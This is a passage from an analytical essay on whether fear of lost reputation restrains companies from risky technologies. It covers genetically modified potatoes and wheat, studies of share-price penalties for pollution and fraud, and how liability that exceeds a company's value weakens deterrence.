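NewLeaf had other problems besides its reputation. In 1995, the year of its launch, American farmers gained a new insecticide, imidacloprid, which worked on beetles that had become resistant to older chemicals. *Modern Techniques in Colorado Potato Beetle (Leptinotarsa decemlineata Say) Control* lists this as one reason the modified potato did not last. Another was that growers had to plant ordinary potatoes alongside NewLeaf, to slow the beetle's resistance to the plant's own toxin. Many were not used to this complication, which farmers could avoid by spraying imidacloprid instead.

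Price also mattered. Kilman (2001) reported in *Monsanto's Genetically Modified Potatoes Find Slim Market, Despite Repelling Bugs* that Monsanto charged extra for the seed while a glut was pushing down the price of potatoes. NewLeaf never had more than 5% of the seed market, and a later version that also resisted a virus hardly improved sales. NewLeaf may have been declining before any large buyer refused it. Industry yearbooks show plantings peaking at 55,000 acres in 1998 and falling to 45,000 in 1999, and farmers had planted the 1999 crop months before McCain's announcement. Kilman's figures, however, place the peak in 1999, so the early decline is uncertain.

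The new insecticide, imidacloprid, explains why NewLeaf stayed small better than it explains the sudden collapse. Farmers could buy it throughout the years when NewLeaf's acreage grew, whereas the refusals came just before the planting season in which that acreage halved. A potato specialist at Ontario's agriculture ministry described both problems to Reschke (2001). The NewLeaf varieties grew well, but their sales "were not very good", and growers worried more about consumers when McCain stopped buying.

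Monsanto played down the controversy and said that it wanted to concentrate on corn, cotton, oilseeds and wheat, which were far bigger markets. That is probably true, but a company would also say it if its largest potential buyers had just rejected its product. Weak sales left Monsanto with little to defend, and the refusals removed the hope that sales would improve. If NewLeaf had already covered half of America's potato fields, Monsanto would have had much more reason to fight for it, and the restaurant chains would have had trouble finding enough other potatoes.

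### Why the soybeans stayed

The food companies that gave up NewLeaf potatoes went on using soya. By 2000 modified varieties made up about half of the American soybean crop, and manufacturers used soya in far more ingredients than they did potatoes. Kilman reported in 2000 that the companies were dropping the modified potato largely because it was the easiest modified crop to remove, since the vast majority of potatoes were still conventional.

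In 2000, American farmers planted 45 million acres of soybeans that could tolerate Roundup, Monsanto's weedkiller. This was 900 times NewLeaf's acreage in 1999. A company that believed genetic modification made food dangerous would have had much more reason to worry about the soybeans.

The potato was worth little. Growers in Idaho saved an estimated $141 an acre with the virus-resistant version of NewLeaf. If every NewLeaf grower in the country had saved as much, the total would have been roughly $7 million a year on 50,000 acres, and farmers kept most of the savings. A restaurant chain might have received slightly better potatoes. Its gain (G in the condition q × L > G) was close to zero, so even a small chance of a campaign justified refusing the potato.

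To avoid modified soya, the same chain would have had to find unmodified beans for its oil, buns and sauces, pay suppliers to keep them separate, and do both again whenever a recipe changed. This would have cost much more than avoiding modified potatoes, though the risk of a campaign may have been just as great.

Frito-Lay's conduct falls somewhere in between. In the winter before it refused NewLeaf, it told its corn farmers to stop growing modified varieties for its snacks. This was a bigger concession than refusing NewLeaf, because corn was much more important to the company. It was feasible partly because Frito-Lay could instruct its corn farmers directly, which a company that buys soya oil on the open market cannot do with the farmers who grow the soya.

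European retailers removed modified soya only from their own-label food, which they could do because American farmers still grew plenty of ordinary beans. Their later retreat from their promise on animal feed is consistent with this, since keeping it required much more ordinary soya.

Reputation can stop a technology most easily before many companies depend on it. Modified soybeans and potatoes reached American farms within about a year of each other. By 1999, when the public argument became heated, farmers had adopted the soybeans so widely that food companies could no longer easily avoid them, while the potatoes were still a niche product. Customers usually hear about a technology only once it is in use, so their pressure may come after many companies already depend on it.

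Modified crops kept spreading even without the food brands' support. Farmers in 23 countries planted about 445 million acres of them in 2015, roughly 12% of the world's cropland, according to Choices' *Experiences and Prospects of Genetically Engineered Crops*. Almost all of that land grew corn, soybeans, cotton or canola. Much of the harvest becomes animal feed, oil or cloth, and few people buying clothes ask whether the cotton was modified.

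### Public anger and measured danger

Most of the companies that gave up modified food did not think it was dangerous. Two years after McCain stopped buying modified potatoes, McCauley told a conference that the company had been responding to the market and that the safety of modified food was not in doubt. "We believe in the science of it," he said of biotechnology. Kilman also found that most food executives considered the technology safe. McCauley had a reason to reassure his audience, which included potato farmers, but a company that had found a hazard would hardly have called the technology necessary "to feed the world".

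The best-known evidence of harm came from British experiments led by Arpad Pusztai, who fed rats potatoes with an added gene for a lectin, a kind of plant protein. The rats appeared to suffer damage to their organs and immune systems. The potatoes were experimental and had a different gene from NewLeaf's, but Pusztai suspected that the modification process itself might have changed them in some unknown way, which would have cast doubt on other modified foods too. Other scientists disputed his methods, and he lost his post, which persuaded many campaigners that somebody was suppressing the truth.

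*Genetically Engineered Crops*, a 2016 review by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, found no substantiated evidence that food from the modified crops then on sale was less safe than food from conventional ones. Among other evidence, the committee compared long-term health records from the United States and Canada, where people had eaten modified food since the mid-1990s, with records from Britain and Western Europe, where people had eaten very little, partly because retailers had avoided it. It found no difference in the pattern of disease that modified food could explain.

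The committee acknowledged that subtle or very slow effects are hard to detect, and its finding does not cover every future crop. Its chair, the entomologist Fred Gould, later defended it against critics. Gould (2017) warned that both blanket approval and blanket condemnation oversimplify the issue and ignore the need for continued scrutiny.

Many of the protesters had objections that this evidence does not address, so it does not show that they were irrational. *Why Science Can't Break* (Doezema, 2019), a review of a book by a former opponent of modified crops, criticises the belief that a single scientific verdict could end the dispute. European campaigners worried about farmers' dependence on multinational companies, about intensive agriculture and about eating something they had not agreed to eat. A feeding trial cannot resolve those objections. *Regulating Gene-Edited Crops*, in Issues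 in Science and Technology, cites research in which people's views of modified crops depended significantly on whether they trusted the institutions that developed and managed the crops.

Customers are entitled to refuse a product for any of these reasons, but the restraint did not match these objections well either. Someone who feared that Monsanto would control the world's seed had far more to fear from soybeans than from NewLeaf. People who disliked chemical farming had a reason to prefer NewLeaf, since farmers who gave it up usually went back to spraying. Whichever objection matters most, the protest removed the product that companies could most easily give up.

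Nobody had shown that the NewLeaf potato harmed anyone, yet the pressure against it worked. The insecticides that replaced it drew much less protest.

### A potato designed to avoid the objections

J.R. Simplot, which had told its farmers to stop growing NewLeaf, began work on its own modified potato at about the time Monsanto was leaving the market. NewLeaf had mainly benefited farmers and contained a gene from a bacterium. Simplot tried to learn from Monsanto's experience by using only potato genes and choosing traits that a consumer might notice or value. Its Innate potato bruises less, keeps longer and browns more slowly after cutting. It also produces less acrylamide, a chemical that forms when people fry or roast starchy food and causes cancer in laboratory animals.

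French fries were an obvious use for such a potato, and McDonald's was one of Simplot's most important customers. But in November 2014, shortly after the US Department of Agriculture cleared Innate, McDonald's said it would not use Innate or any other modified potato, according to Modern Farmer's *McDonald's Refuses To Buy GM Potatoes For Its Fries*. McDonald's had by then refused modified potatoes for 14 years, much longer than the British supermarkets kept their promise on animal feed.

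Simplot had removed two of the usual objections and added a possible health benefit, but McDonald's still had little to gain from being first to use the potato, while a headline about modified fries could have cost the company a lot of money. Customers were not demanding fries with less acrylamide, and buyers paid no premium for potatoes that formed less of it. As with sterile seed, pressure against genetic modification also blocked a use of it that might have improved safety.

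Simplot has sold Innate potatoes in the United States since May 2015, fresh, pre-cut and for use in potato chips. For the launch, it licensed growers and tracked the crop to keep it separate from other potatoes, and it stayed out of the frozen fry market.

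## Genetically modified wheat, withdrawn in 2004 and later sold by another company

On 10 May 2004 Monsanto shelved Roundup Ready wheat, which would have been the first genetically modified wheat on the market. Like the company's soybeans, the wheat could survive the weedkiller Roundup. As with the modified potato, large buyers refused the crop, but this time they did so before any seed had been sold. Monsanto heard of the refusal mostly from farmers.

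### How the refusal reached Monsanto

The resistance began with shoppers in Europe and Japan. Most modified corn and soya feeds animals or becomes fuel, but people eat wheat directly, as bread or noodles. Official approval would not have ended the resistance. The week after Monsanto's announcement, the European Union allowed modified sweet corn into its markets. Pielke (2004), in *Mixed Messages on GMOs*, quotes the EU's health commissioner as saying that food safety was "not an issue" and that new labelling rules left the choice to consumers. A miller who bought modified wheat could therefore expect the bread to be labelled, and shoppers could refuse to buy it.

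Millers passed this worry on to the exporters who supplied them. The largest exporter, the Canadian Wheat Board, was a farmer-controlled body that sold the Prairie provinces' wheat in more than 70 countries. On the day of Monsanto's announcement, the Canadian Wheat Board (2004) said that customers who had bought 87% of the previous year's spring wheat did not want modified wheat and would not buy it. Down To Earth's *Rounded up* gives the same figure as the share of the board's buyers who had asked for guarantees that their wheat was not modified. Buyers who want a guarantee might still accept ordinary wheat from a country that also grows modified wheat, as might buyers who refuse modified wheat, if somebody can keep the two apart for them.

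The board was campaigning against the product, so it had a reason to choose the stronger wording. Customers may also make threats they would not carry out. But the board could not test the threat without risking its export trade.

The farmers did not oppose genetic modification in general. Many in Canada and the United States had grown modified canola, maize, cotton and soya for years. The board said it would support any biotechnology product with a net benefit for farmers and their customers. But according to Down To Earth, it threatened Monsanto with legal action over the wheat.

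### Why one farmer's wheat put another's exports at risk

Grain from many farms ends up in the same elevators, trains and ships. In 2004 Canada had no system that could keep modified and ordinary wheat apart well enough to satisfy the Canadian Wheat Board's customers. A farmer who never planted Roundup Ready wheat could therefore lose a sale because a neighbour had planted it.

Even a few growers could have affected much of the trade. Suppose one farmer in a hundred had planted the modified wheat, and each ship carried grain from 100 farms chosen at random. The chance that a ship carried none of it would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so nearly two ships in three would have carried some. A buyer who tolerated a small trace might still have accepted many of those cargoes, but a buyer who tolerated none would have rejected them.

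The seed could have spread even if it made farmers as a group poorer. In another invented example, the 20% of farmers with the worst weeds earn an extra $10 an acre by planting it, while nervous buyers pay every farmer $5 an acre less. The extra earnings average $2 an acre across all farms, so farmers as a group lose $3 an acre. But each farmer who plants the seed is still $5 an acre ahead, and would not get the old price back by giving it up alone.

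The wheat board had reason to consider the whole loss because it returned its sales revenue, after costs, to all the farmers it served. Canadian regulators did not have to consider that loss. The board called this a gap in the rules and wanted the government to weigh costs and benefits before a modified crop was released.

Farmers who did not want the wheat would have suffered if others planted it. Many of them were Monsanto's customers rather than strangers, because they bought its other seed or weedkiller, and a large organisation spoke for them. People harmed by a technology rarely have that much influence over the company that sells it.

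### Monsanto's explanation and its critics'

Carl Casale, a Monsanto executive vice-president, called the deferral a business decision and pointed out that North American spring wheat acreage had fallen by nearly 25% since 1997. In the company's press release, he also said the wheat was less attractive than Monsanto's other projects and would benefit only some growers. Monsanto planned to wait for other modified wheat traits, such as resistance to the fungal disease fusarium, which it expected to be ready in four to eight years.

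Critics quoted in The Western Producer's *Monsanto shelves GM wheat* (2004) called this explanation a smokescreen. The president of Canada's National Farmers Union said opposition had been "overwhelming". An organic farmers' group seeking a court injunction against the wheat thought its lawsuit had influenced the debate worldwide. Trish Jordan, a spokesperson for Monsanto Canada, denied that consumers were in revolt or that activists had any effect, but acknowledged that the lack of support from farm groups, including the wheat board, had played a part.

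Everyone quoted had something to gain from their version. Activists wanted credit for a victory, and a company that admits to giving way may attract more campaigns. The most convincing source is therefore Daren Coppock, who ran the US National Association of Wheat Growers. His association wanted modified wheat, so it had little reason to exaggerate the resistance to it, but he also thought market acceptance was the main issue.

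The fall in acreage did make the product less valuable, but it does not explain the timing well. When Monsanto gave up the potato in 2001, four years into the decline that Casale cited, it named wheat among the bigger markets it wanted to concentrate on. By 2004 it had also applied for approval of the wheat in Canada and the United States.

The two explanations overlap. A farmer who expects trouble selling the harvest will not pay extra for the seed, so the buyers' refusal was one reason the business looked unattractive. In the condition q × L > G, the refusal reduced G, the profit from the wheat. Monsanto also risked L, its good relations with farmers who bought its other products. The deferral counts as reputational self-regulation only if the wheat could otherwise have made money, which is likely but unproven.

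Monsanto gave up little by withdrawing the wheat. Down To Earth puts its investment in wheat at about $5 million in 2003–04, less than 1% of a research and development budget of about $500 million. Press claims that the company had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over seven years are hard to reconcile with that figure. At that rate, seven years of spending would total $35 million. To reach even $200 million, Monsanto would have had to spend an average of more than $32 million a year in the other six.

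Monsanto might have spent hundreds of millions of dollars if it had already cut the programme back sharply by 2003, or if that figure includes work on Roundup tolerance for other crops. But that would be well above the $115 million that Bayer gives as the cost of bringing a modified trait to market, and Monsanto already had this trait in soybeans. The lower figure is more credible, although it covers only one year. Neither figure measures what Monsanto sacrificed by withdrawing the wheat, because the money was already spent. The company gave up the profit it could still expect, which was small if most of the crop's buyers would refuse it.

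Monsanto did not promise to stay out of wheat. In *Monsanto pulls Canada wheat plans*, Jordan told Ungar that the company would not start work on a second trait until a first one was on the market. She suggested that another company might get a better reception than Monsanto had.

### The company that sold it instead

Bioceres Crop Solutions, of Rosario, Argentina, was the first company to sell genetically modified wheat seed. Its HB4 wheat has a sunflower gene that helps it tolerate drought, and it survives the weedkiller glufosinate. Bioceres claims that HB4 yields about 20% more than conventional seed in a drought, according to AgWeb's *Argentine Company First to Sell GM Wheat Seeds*. After years of tests and pilot planting with a few farmers, the company had begun supplying seed to farm shops in Argentina by the summer of 2024. Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay had by then approved the crop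 for planting.

Bioceres had less to fear from critics than Monsanto did, because it had no consumer brand and far fewer people had heard of it. It also had more to gain, since the division that sold its seed brought in about a fifth of its revenue in the year to June 2024.

The company still needed buyers for the grain. It first used identity preservation, which means keeping a crop separate from the field to the customer. By September 2024, about 20 Argentine flour mills were buying HB4, and farmers had sown hundreds of thousands of hectares in a country with about 6 million hectares of wheat, according to chief executive Federico Trucco in UkrAgroConsult's *GMO Wheat Developer Plunges Most in Two Years Amid Setbacks*. This was well short of the company's plan. Trucco blamed the industry's continuing doubts about modified wheat and the high royalties farmers had to pay.

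The US Department of Agriculture approved HB4 for growing in August 2024, but American farmers will probably not plant it before 2029 or 2030. The Western Producer's *Genetically modified wheat gets closer to reality in U.S* (2025) quotes a trade specialist at U.S. Wheat Associates, an industry group, who expected the remaining work to take three to five years or more. Breeders must still put the trait into American varieties and test them in the field. He thought approval in export markets was perhaps the most important step.

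In September 2025 Bioceres gave the Colorado Wheat Research Foundation, a non-profit governed by farmers, exclusive American rights to the trait. The foundation can license it to any interested breeding programme. Wheat growers' organisations had helped keep Monsanto's product off the market, and one of them now controls access to its successor in the United States.

Bioceres has since run into serious trouble. In January 2026 it announced that it would stop producing seed and leave HB4 wheat sales in Argentina to Natal Seeds, according to Ecos365's *Bioceres deja de producir semillas y cede comercialización a empresas argentinas* (2026). La Nación's *Cayeron un 22% las ventas de Bioceres Crop Solutions* reported that the company's total revenue fell 22% to $53.8 million in the quarter ending 30 September, partly because it no longer sold seed.

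Bioceres shares cost about $0.24 in October 2026, down from $16 in November 2021. Punto Biz's *Bioceres gana aire en Nasdaq* (2026) reported that the company has until 15 March 2027 to raise the price above $1, as Nasdaq requires.

Resistance to modified wheat explains only part of this. Bioceres missed a payment on about $110 million of debt, and its creditors seized ProFarm, a business it had bought for about $240 million. La Nación's *Millones en juego* reports that people in the market blamed the resulting lawsuit for the low share price. Demand for farm supplies in Argentina had also weakened. Other companies therefore cannot tell from Bioceres whether modified wheat can make money.

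HB4 may outlast Bioceres, because Natal Seeds and the Colorado foundation can keep selling or developing it. But Bioceres is still responsible for obtaining export approvals for the American crop. If Bioceres runs out of money, planting in the United States could be delayed further.

### How long the delay lasted

Monsanto's estimate implied that modified wheat would return between 2008 and 2012. But about 20 years passed after the 2004 withdrawal before any company openly sold modified wheat seed, and in the United States the delay will be at least 25 years if planting begins in 2029.

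Monsanto deserves credit for only part of that time, because the same buyers would have resisted another company's wheat and no competitor was ready to replace Monsanto in 2004. But by deferring its wheat, Monsanto preserved the buyers' ability to refuse. Modified soya had spread too widely for food companies to avoid it easily, and modified wheat might have done the same within a few harvests if Monsanto had started selling it.

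Ken Ritter, who chaired the Canadian Wheat Board, had said that Monsanto's wheat offered "few agronomic benefits". The new wheat yields more in a dry year, so it could appeal even to farmers who had no trouble with weeds. Slow sales in Argentina show that this benefit alone did not overcome the industry's doubts.

Regulators had to approve the wheat, but even with that approval, American farmers have not yet planted it. Buyers' consent probably mattered most. Enough Argentine mills accepted HB4 for sales to begin, while American growers are still waiting for the countries that import their wheat to accept it.

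In 2004 Coppock called the delay a chance "to do our homework", and Patty Rosher, a manager at the Canadian Wheat Board, wanted better rules in place before Monsanto's next application. The American industry now has principles for introducing modified wheat, and Bioceres must follow them under its agreement with the foundation. It has to seek approval in the main export markets, set limits for accidental traces, and provide tests and certified seed. These measures address much of what worried the board in 2004, but they will protect other farmers only if importing countries accept the limits.

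The delay gave Canada and the United States this extra time, but no control over what other countries did. Argentina could start growing modified wheat once it had a willing supplier, its own government's approval and enough mills to buy the grain. Canada, which exports a large share of its wheat, remains cautious. A director at Cereals Canada, an industry association, said access to foreign markets was still a critical factor for any such technology.

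## Environmental violations and what share prices show about harm to strangers

Many shoppers who refused modified food feared for their own health, and the farmers who resisted modified wheat feared for their own exports. A factory that poisons a river, by contrast, mostly harms people who have never bought anything from it, and its customers lose nothing by staying. Economists have used share prices to test whether companies that harm strangers this way lose more than the law makes them pay.

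### How to measure a reputational penalty

The measurement starts, like King's work on boycotts, with the abnormal return, which is the part of a share-price movement that the market as a whole does not explain. Multiplying it by the company's market value gives the amount that investors expect the news to cost. The researchers then subtract the legal costs:

reputational penalty = abnormal fall in value − fines − damages − repair costs

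Suppose a chemical company is worth $10 billion and its shares usually move 1.2% when the market moves 1%. On the day a newspaper reports a leak, the market falls 1% and the company's shares fall 3.2%. The abnormal fall is 2%, or $200 million. If the company eventually pays $20 million in fines, $30 million in damages and $110 million to clean up the site, investors must have expected to lose the remaining $40 million in some other way, for example because customers would leave or lenders would charge more.

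The method assumes that investors' estimates of the legal costs are about right on average, even though courts and regulators often set those costs years later. It also counts the rest of the loss in market value as reputational, even if part of it comes from lawyers' fees or the lost profit from an activity the company had to stop.

### Environmental violations from 1980 to 2000

The best-known study of this kind, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005), covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and measured share prices over two days around the first press report. Companies lost an average of 1.69% of their value when that report was an allegation, and 1.58% when it announced formal charges. These figures come from a summary of the article, published under the same title by the asset manager Mirova.

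Legal costs were also large. Where the researchers had figures, fines or damage awards averaged $13.2 million, and the bill for repairing the damage or complying with the law averaged $93.6 million, both in 2000 dollars. Together they averaged 2.26% of a company's market value, while the average fall in value was only 0.62%. The average fall is probably so small because it includes cases that the newspaper first reported when the company settled, by which time investors often knew about them. Without those cases, legal costs equalled about four-fifths of the fall, and the remainder was too small to distinguish statistically from zero.

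Share prices also fell further when the eventual fine or damage award was larger. The type of pollution and who brought the case made no clear difference. Karpoff and colleagues concluded that legal and regulatory penalties were the main discipline on polluters, and that reputational penalties added little.

An earlier working paper, *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999), describes some of the violations. It used 283 cases from the Wall Street Journal between 1980 and 1991. In one, prosecutors charged FMC with giving the government false data about a toxic solvent it had released into a West Virginia river. In another, a Kerr-McGee storage tank ruptured and spread radioactive gas over part of Oklahoma. International Paper paid a fine of $990,000 for air pollution at a pulp mill in Maine and agreed to spend $4.2 million on equipment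 to control it.

For 35 of the cases that began with an allegation or charge, the working paper could compare the fall in value with the penalty the company paid. The average fall was 1.55% and the average penalty was 1.70%. These figures are close, but the reported test statistic implies a margin of error of nearly two percentage points. The data can therefore rule out a very large average reputational penalty, but not a modest one, such as 1% of the company's value.

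The treatment of repair costs is another weakness. In the 2005 study the average repair bill was seven times the average fine, yet share prices tracked the fines, not the repairs. Perhaps investors already knew about the contaminated sites and had allowed for the cleanup cost. If so, subtracting the whole bill removes a cost that was never part of the fall in share prices, which makes the reputational penalty look too small. But the 1999 paper also left out lawyers' fees and the profit companies lost by stopping the pollution, which makes the penalty look too large. It is hard to tell which error matters more.

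Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the 2005 analysis and got the same result. They then applied the method to more recent violations. Share prices fell less than before, and there was still no significant reputational penalty on average. Legal penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' value, so the law had become a proportionally weaker deterrent, and reputation had not made up the difference. Wehrly worked on both studies, so the second is not a fully independent check.

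All these companies were accused of breaking the law. A company that harms strangers without breaking the law pays no fine, so it may lose almost nothing unless the harm prompts a campaign against it.

### Fraud against customers and investors

Companies that cheat the people they do business with lose much more than companies that harm strangers. A 1993 study by Karpoff and Lott found that when a company defrauded private parties, lost reputation made up over 90% of the total penalty, and criminal fines and other court-imposed costs were only a small part.

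Comparing that figure with the pollution results is risky, because the two studies used different companies and different kinds of news. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015) compared both kinds of misconduct within one sample. It also avoided a problem with American cases, where news of an investigation, a charge, a settlement and private lawsuits can come out over several years. From 2001 to January 2011, British financial regulators normally named a company only when they had finished the case and were announcing the fine, and shareholders hardly ever sued afterwards.

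The researchers started with 341 announcements. They removed those about individuals and unlisted companies, then those in which the news had leaked, the compensation was unknown or something else might have moved the share price. This left 40 cases. They measured share prices over three days, and the averages below are percentages of the company's market value.

| Who was harmed | Cases | Change in share price | Fines and compensation | Change left after those costs |
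|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Customers or investors | 26 | −2.62% | 0.31% | −2.31% |
| Strangers | 14 | +0.24% | 0.19% | +0.43% |

Companies in the first group had harmed customers or investors by selling unsuitable financial products, running misleading advertisements or disclosing important news too late. Those in the second group had harmed strangers by having weak controls against money laundering, trading to move a share price or failing to report transactions. Fines were slightly larger relative to company value in the second group, but share prices rose slightly. The rise was not statistically significant, and Armour and colleagues suggest that it might reflect relief that the regulator had not found misconduct against customers.

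Across all 40 cases, the reputational penalty was nearly nine times the fines, or about five times the fines and compensation together. The researchers checked whether the penalty simply reflected the profit a company would lose by ending profitable misconduct. Among the cases that harmed customers or investors, they compared misconduct that clearly raised profits, such as misleading advertising, with misconduct that did not, such as poor protection of customers' data. The reputational penalty did not differ significantly between the two groups.

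The British study would be thin evidence about dangerous technology on its own, because fourteen cases are few and weak controls against money laundering are very different from poisoning a river. But its results are consistent with the research on pollution and, according to the paper, with most of the earlier studies that Karpoff surveyed in 2012.

### Why customers punish one and not the other

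Customers who learn that their bank has cheated others have a selfish reason to leave, because they could be cheated next. Investors who have been misled once will also be protecting themselves when they want a higher return before trusting the company again.

Karpoff and colleagues contrast this with an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. Fishermen downstream suffer, but they buy nothing from the company, so they have no business to take elsewhere. The company's customers can leave, but the metal they receive is as good as before, so they would be taking on the trouble of switching for the fishermen's benefit.

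This also helps to explain why food companies gave up modified potatoes so readily. Their customers ate the product, so even a small doubt about its safety concerned their own health. Companies can still face pressure over harm to others, as Heinz and Coca-Cola did, but both sold cheap products with obvious substitutes.

Harming strangers can also hurt a company less directly. Customers may suspect that a company that falsifies its pollution records would also falsify its quality tests. A waste company that breaks the rules may have more trouble finding a town that will accept its next incinerator. The 1999 paper discusses both possibilities, but its results suggest that these effects are small on average.

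If customers already punish fraud by taking their business elsewhere, the law can fine it less than an equally harmful wrong against strangers. Suppose a fraud and a chemical spill each do $100 million of damage, and the authorities catch every offender. If the fraud costs the company $90 million in lost business, a $10 million fine brings the total penalty up to the harm. If the spill costs it no business, the fine has to be the full $100 million. A column about the British study on VoxEU, an economics website, also concludes that regulators should impose much larger penalties for wrongs against third parties.

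### What share prices may miss

A share price reflects only what investors know and expect. If a chemical causes cancer 20 years after people breathe it, and nobody foresees this, the cancer will not lower the price when the first leak is reported. The 1999 paper offers a limited test of whether investors underreact. In 64 cases the newspaper later published more information, and share prices fell a further 0.37% on average, which was not statistically significant. This suggests that investors had judged most cases about right the first time. But a second article in a business newspaper is a weak test for harm that takes years to appear.

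Averages may also be a poor guide to famous disasters. Most of the violations were routine compared with the Deepwater Horizon spill, which kept BP in the news for months. The 1999 sample included the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, but it used only the damages reported by 1991, and a jury awarded $5.3 billion in 1994. Legal costs after such a disaster can be enormous, so even a collapse in the share price does not prove that the reputational penalty was large. Drivers' quick return to BP suggests that lost petrol sales were not the main cost of Deepwater Horizon, although the company could also have lost the trust of governments and business partners.

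The 2005 sample is also old. Mirova notes that it ends before social media and mainstream sustainable investing, either of which could have made investors more sensitive to pollution. Brady and colleagues found no sign of this in their newer data, but their paper appeared in 2019, so it cannot show whether investors have changed since.

Researchers can also study only the companies that reputation failed to restrain. Companies with the most to lose may have spent heavily to avoid violations, which would keep them out of the sample. The measured penalties would then understate the threat that careful companies respond to. This is a reasonable objection to treating the reputational penalty for pollution as zero. It does less to explain the gap between the penalties for pollution and fraud, because the companies most afraid of a fraud scandal would be missing from the fraud studies too.

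The 1999 paper also raises the possibility that many of the violations did little harm. If so, customers would have been right to ignore them, and the legal penalties would have been too high. This may be true of some of the smaller cases, but it is a poor reason to expect customers to respond in proportion when the harm is serious.

### A company can lose only what it is worth

Even if customers cared about strangers as much as about themselves and would destroy any company that caused a disaster, reputation would be a weak restraint on the worst risks. This is because the loss L in the condition q × L > G cannot exceed the company's value, V, however much damage the company does.

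If using a hypothetical technology would earn a company $10 billion but carry a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected harm to society would be $100 billion. This is ten times the profit, so the company should not use it.

If the company is worth $100 billion, it expects to lose at most 1% of that, or $1 billion, and goes ahead because it stands to gain $10 billion. If it is worth $1.4 trillion, it expects to lose up to $14 billion and refrains. The largest possible expected loss equals the profit when the company is worth $1 trillion.

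More generally, let p be the chance of a disaster and H the damage it would do. The expected harm exceeds the profit when p × H > G, but fear for the company's own value can stop it only when p × V > G. A company therefore has a reason to take a risk that society should refuse whenever

V < G/p < H

In the example G/p is $1 trillion, which lies between the smaller company's value and the damage.

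If the disaster were ten times as bad but only a tenth as likely, with a 0.1% chance of $100 trillion in damage, the expected harm would still be $100 billion. But the larger company would expect to lose at most $1.4 billion, so it would go ahead as well. Fear of losing the company works least well against disasters that are very unlikely and extremely large.

In this example, the larger company has more reason to refrain partly because both companies earn the same profit from the technology. If it also earned 14 times as much from the technology, its size would give it no extra reason. Large companies may also lose a smaller share of their value after misconduct. Armour and colleagues found this in some of their tests, and the 1999 environmental study found that share prices fell by a smaller percentage at larger companies.

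A company's incentive to be careful also depends on what it would be worth without the technology. A company with several profitable businesses can give up one risky use and keep most of its value. If nearly all of a company's value comes from that use, giving it up could cost almost as much as a disaster would, and the disaster might never happen. A company close to bankruptcy has even less reason to be careful because it has little left to lose.

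### The judgment-proof problem

The same limit weakens legal liability. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed what happens when people or companies cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability. Shavell also describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars in losses, but the utility can lose only $100 million, so it may build a plant that it should not build, and it may then spend too little on safety.

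Shavell's model explains the second mistake. Let x be the cost of taking care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as care increases, and H the harm. The best amount of care for society minimises

x + p(x) × H

Now suppose the law makes the company pay for any accident, whether or not it was careless, but the company has assets of only y. If it cares only about its average gain or loss, it chooses the amount of care that minimises

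x + p(x) × y

When a company's assets (y) are smaller than the harm an accident would cause (H), the company gets too little benefit from preventing the accident. Suppose a $2 million safety system would cut the chance of a $5 billion accident from 0.2% to 0.1%. The system would save society an expected $5 million. A utility with only $100 million to lose would save an expected $100,000, so it would not buy the system.

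The problem is smaller when a company is liable only for negligence, because it can then avoid liability entirely by taking the care the law requires. But a company with few enough assets will still not take that care. One that does pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may take on a dangerous activity too readily.

Reputation cannot simply fill the gap that liability leaves, because both penalties reduce the value of the same company. If a court's damages would already bankrupt it, its owners have nothing more to lose when angry customers leave. In the 1999 environmental sample, several companies faced claims or clean-up costs greater than the market value of their shares. One was Charter Company, which faced a $1.8 billion lawsuit over dioxin, a highly toxic chemical. The researchers presumed that investors expected the final bills to be lower, but investors could not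 have lost more than their shares were worth anyway.

Shavell considers compulsory insurance as one remedy. A company would have to pay for the expected harm before it took the risk. In the example of a 1% chance of $10 trillion in damage, a fair premium would be $100 billion, which no company would pay to earn $10 billion. Few companies would buy such insurance voluntarily, since most of the premium would cover losses they could never pay themselves.

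Insurance can also make matters worse when the insurer cannot observe how careful a company is, because the company can then take less care without paying a higher premium. Requiring companies to hold a minimum level of assets avoids that problem but shuts out smaller companies, including some that could pay for the expected harm. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines both remedies and finds these same kinds of advantages and drawbacks.

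After a catastrophe, the insurer may also be unable to pay. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power with the most advanced AI systems and argues that either could cause more harm than its industry could compensate for. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for nuclear accidents at the most insurance the industry can obtain. The cap helps victims receive money quickly, but the damage from an accident can still exceed it.

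Safety regulation does not depend on what a company could pay afterwards, but regulators have to know which precautions to demand. Shavell also considers criminal punishment. The threat of prison may deter a manager who would gamble with the company's money.

### Whether owners and staff would protect themselves

One could reply that a catastrophe would also harm a company's owners and staff. They have homes, families and other investments, so V leaves out much of what they could lose.

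This restrains the owners less than it may seem. The company in the earlier example is worth $100 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. Suppose its shareholders would personally bear 2% of the damage, or $200 billion, in addition to losing the company. A 1% chance of losing $300 billion is an expected loss of $3 billion, still well below the $10 billion profit. They would have to bear more than 9% of the damage before they were financially better off refraining. Large investment funds that own shares in almost every company might come closer to bearing 9% than a founder would, but they seldom decide how one company uses a technology.

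The argument is stronger when staff could die. Few people would accept a 1% chance of death for an ordinary bonus, and the size of their employer does not limit what they would lose. But their selfish concern covers only themselves and the people they love, so it gives them the same reason to prevent an accident that would kill a hundred people, themselves included, as one that would kill a hundred million.

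Managers must also believe in the danger. People who consider a project reckless are more likely to leave it or never join, so those who remain may be unusually confident that it is safe. Even frightened managers may go ahead if they expect a rival to take the same risk, because holding back would lose them the profit without making them much safer.

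## Chemical plants and nuclear power after Bhopal and Three Mile Island

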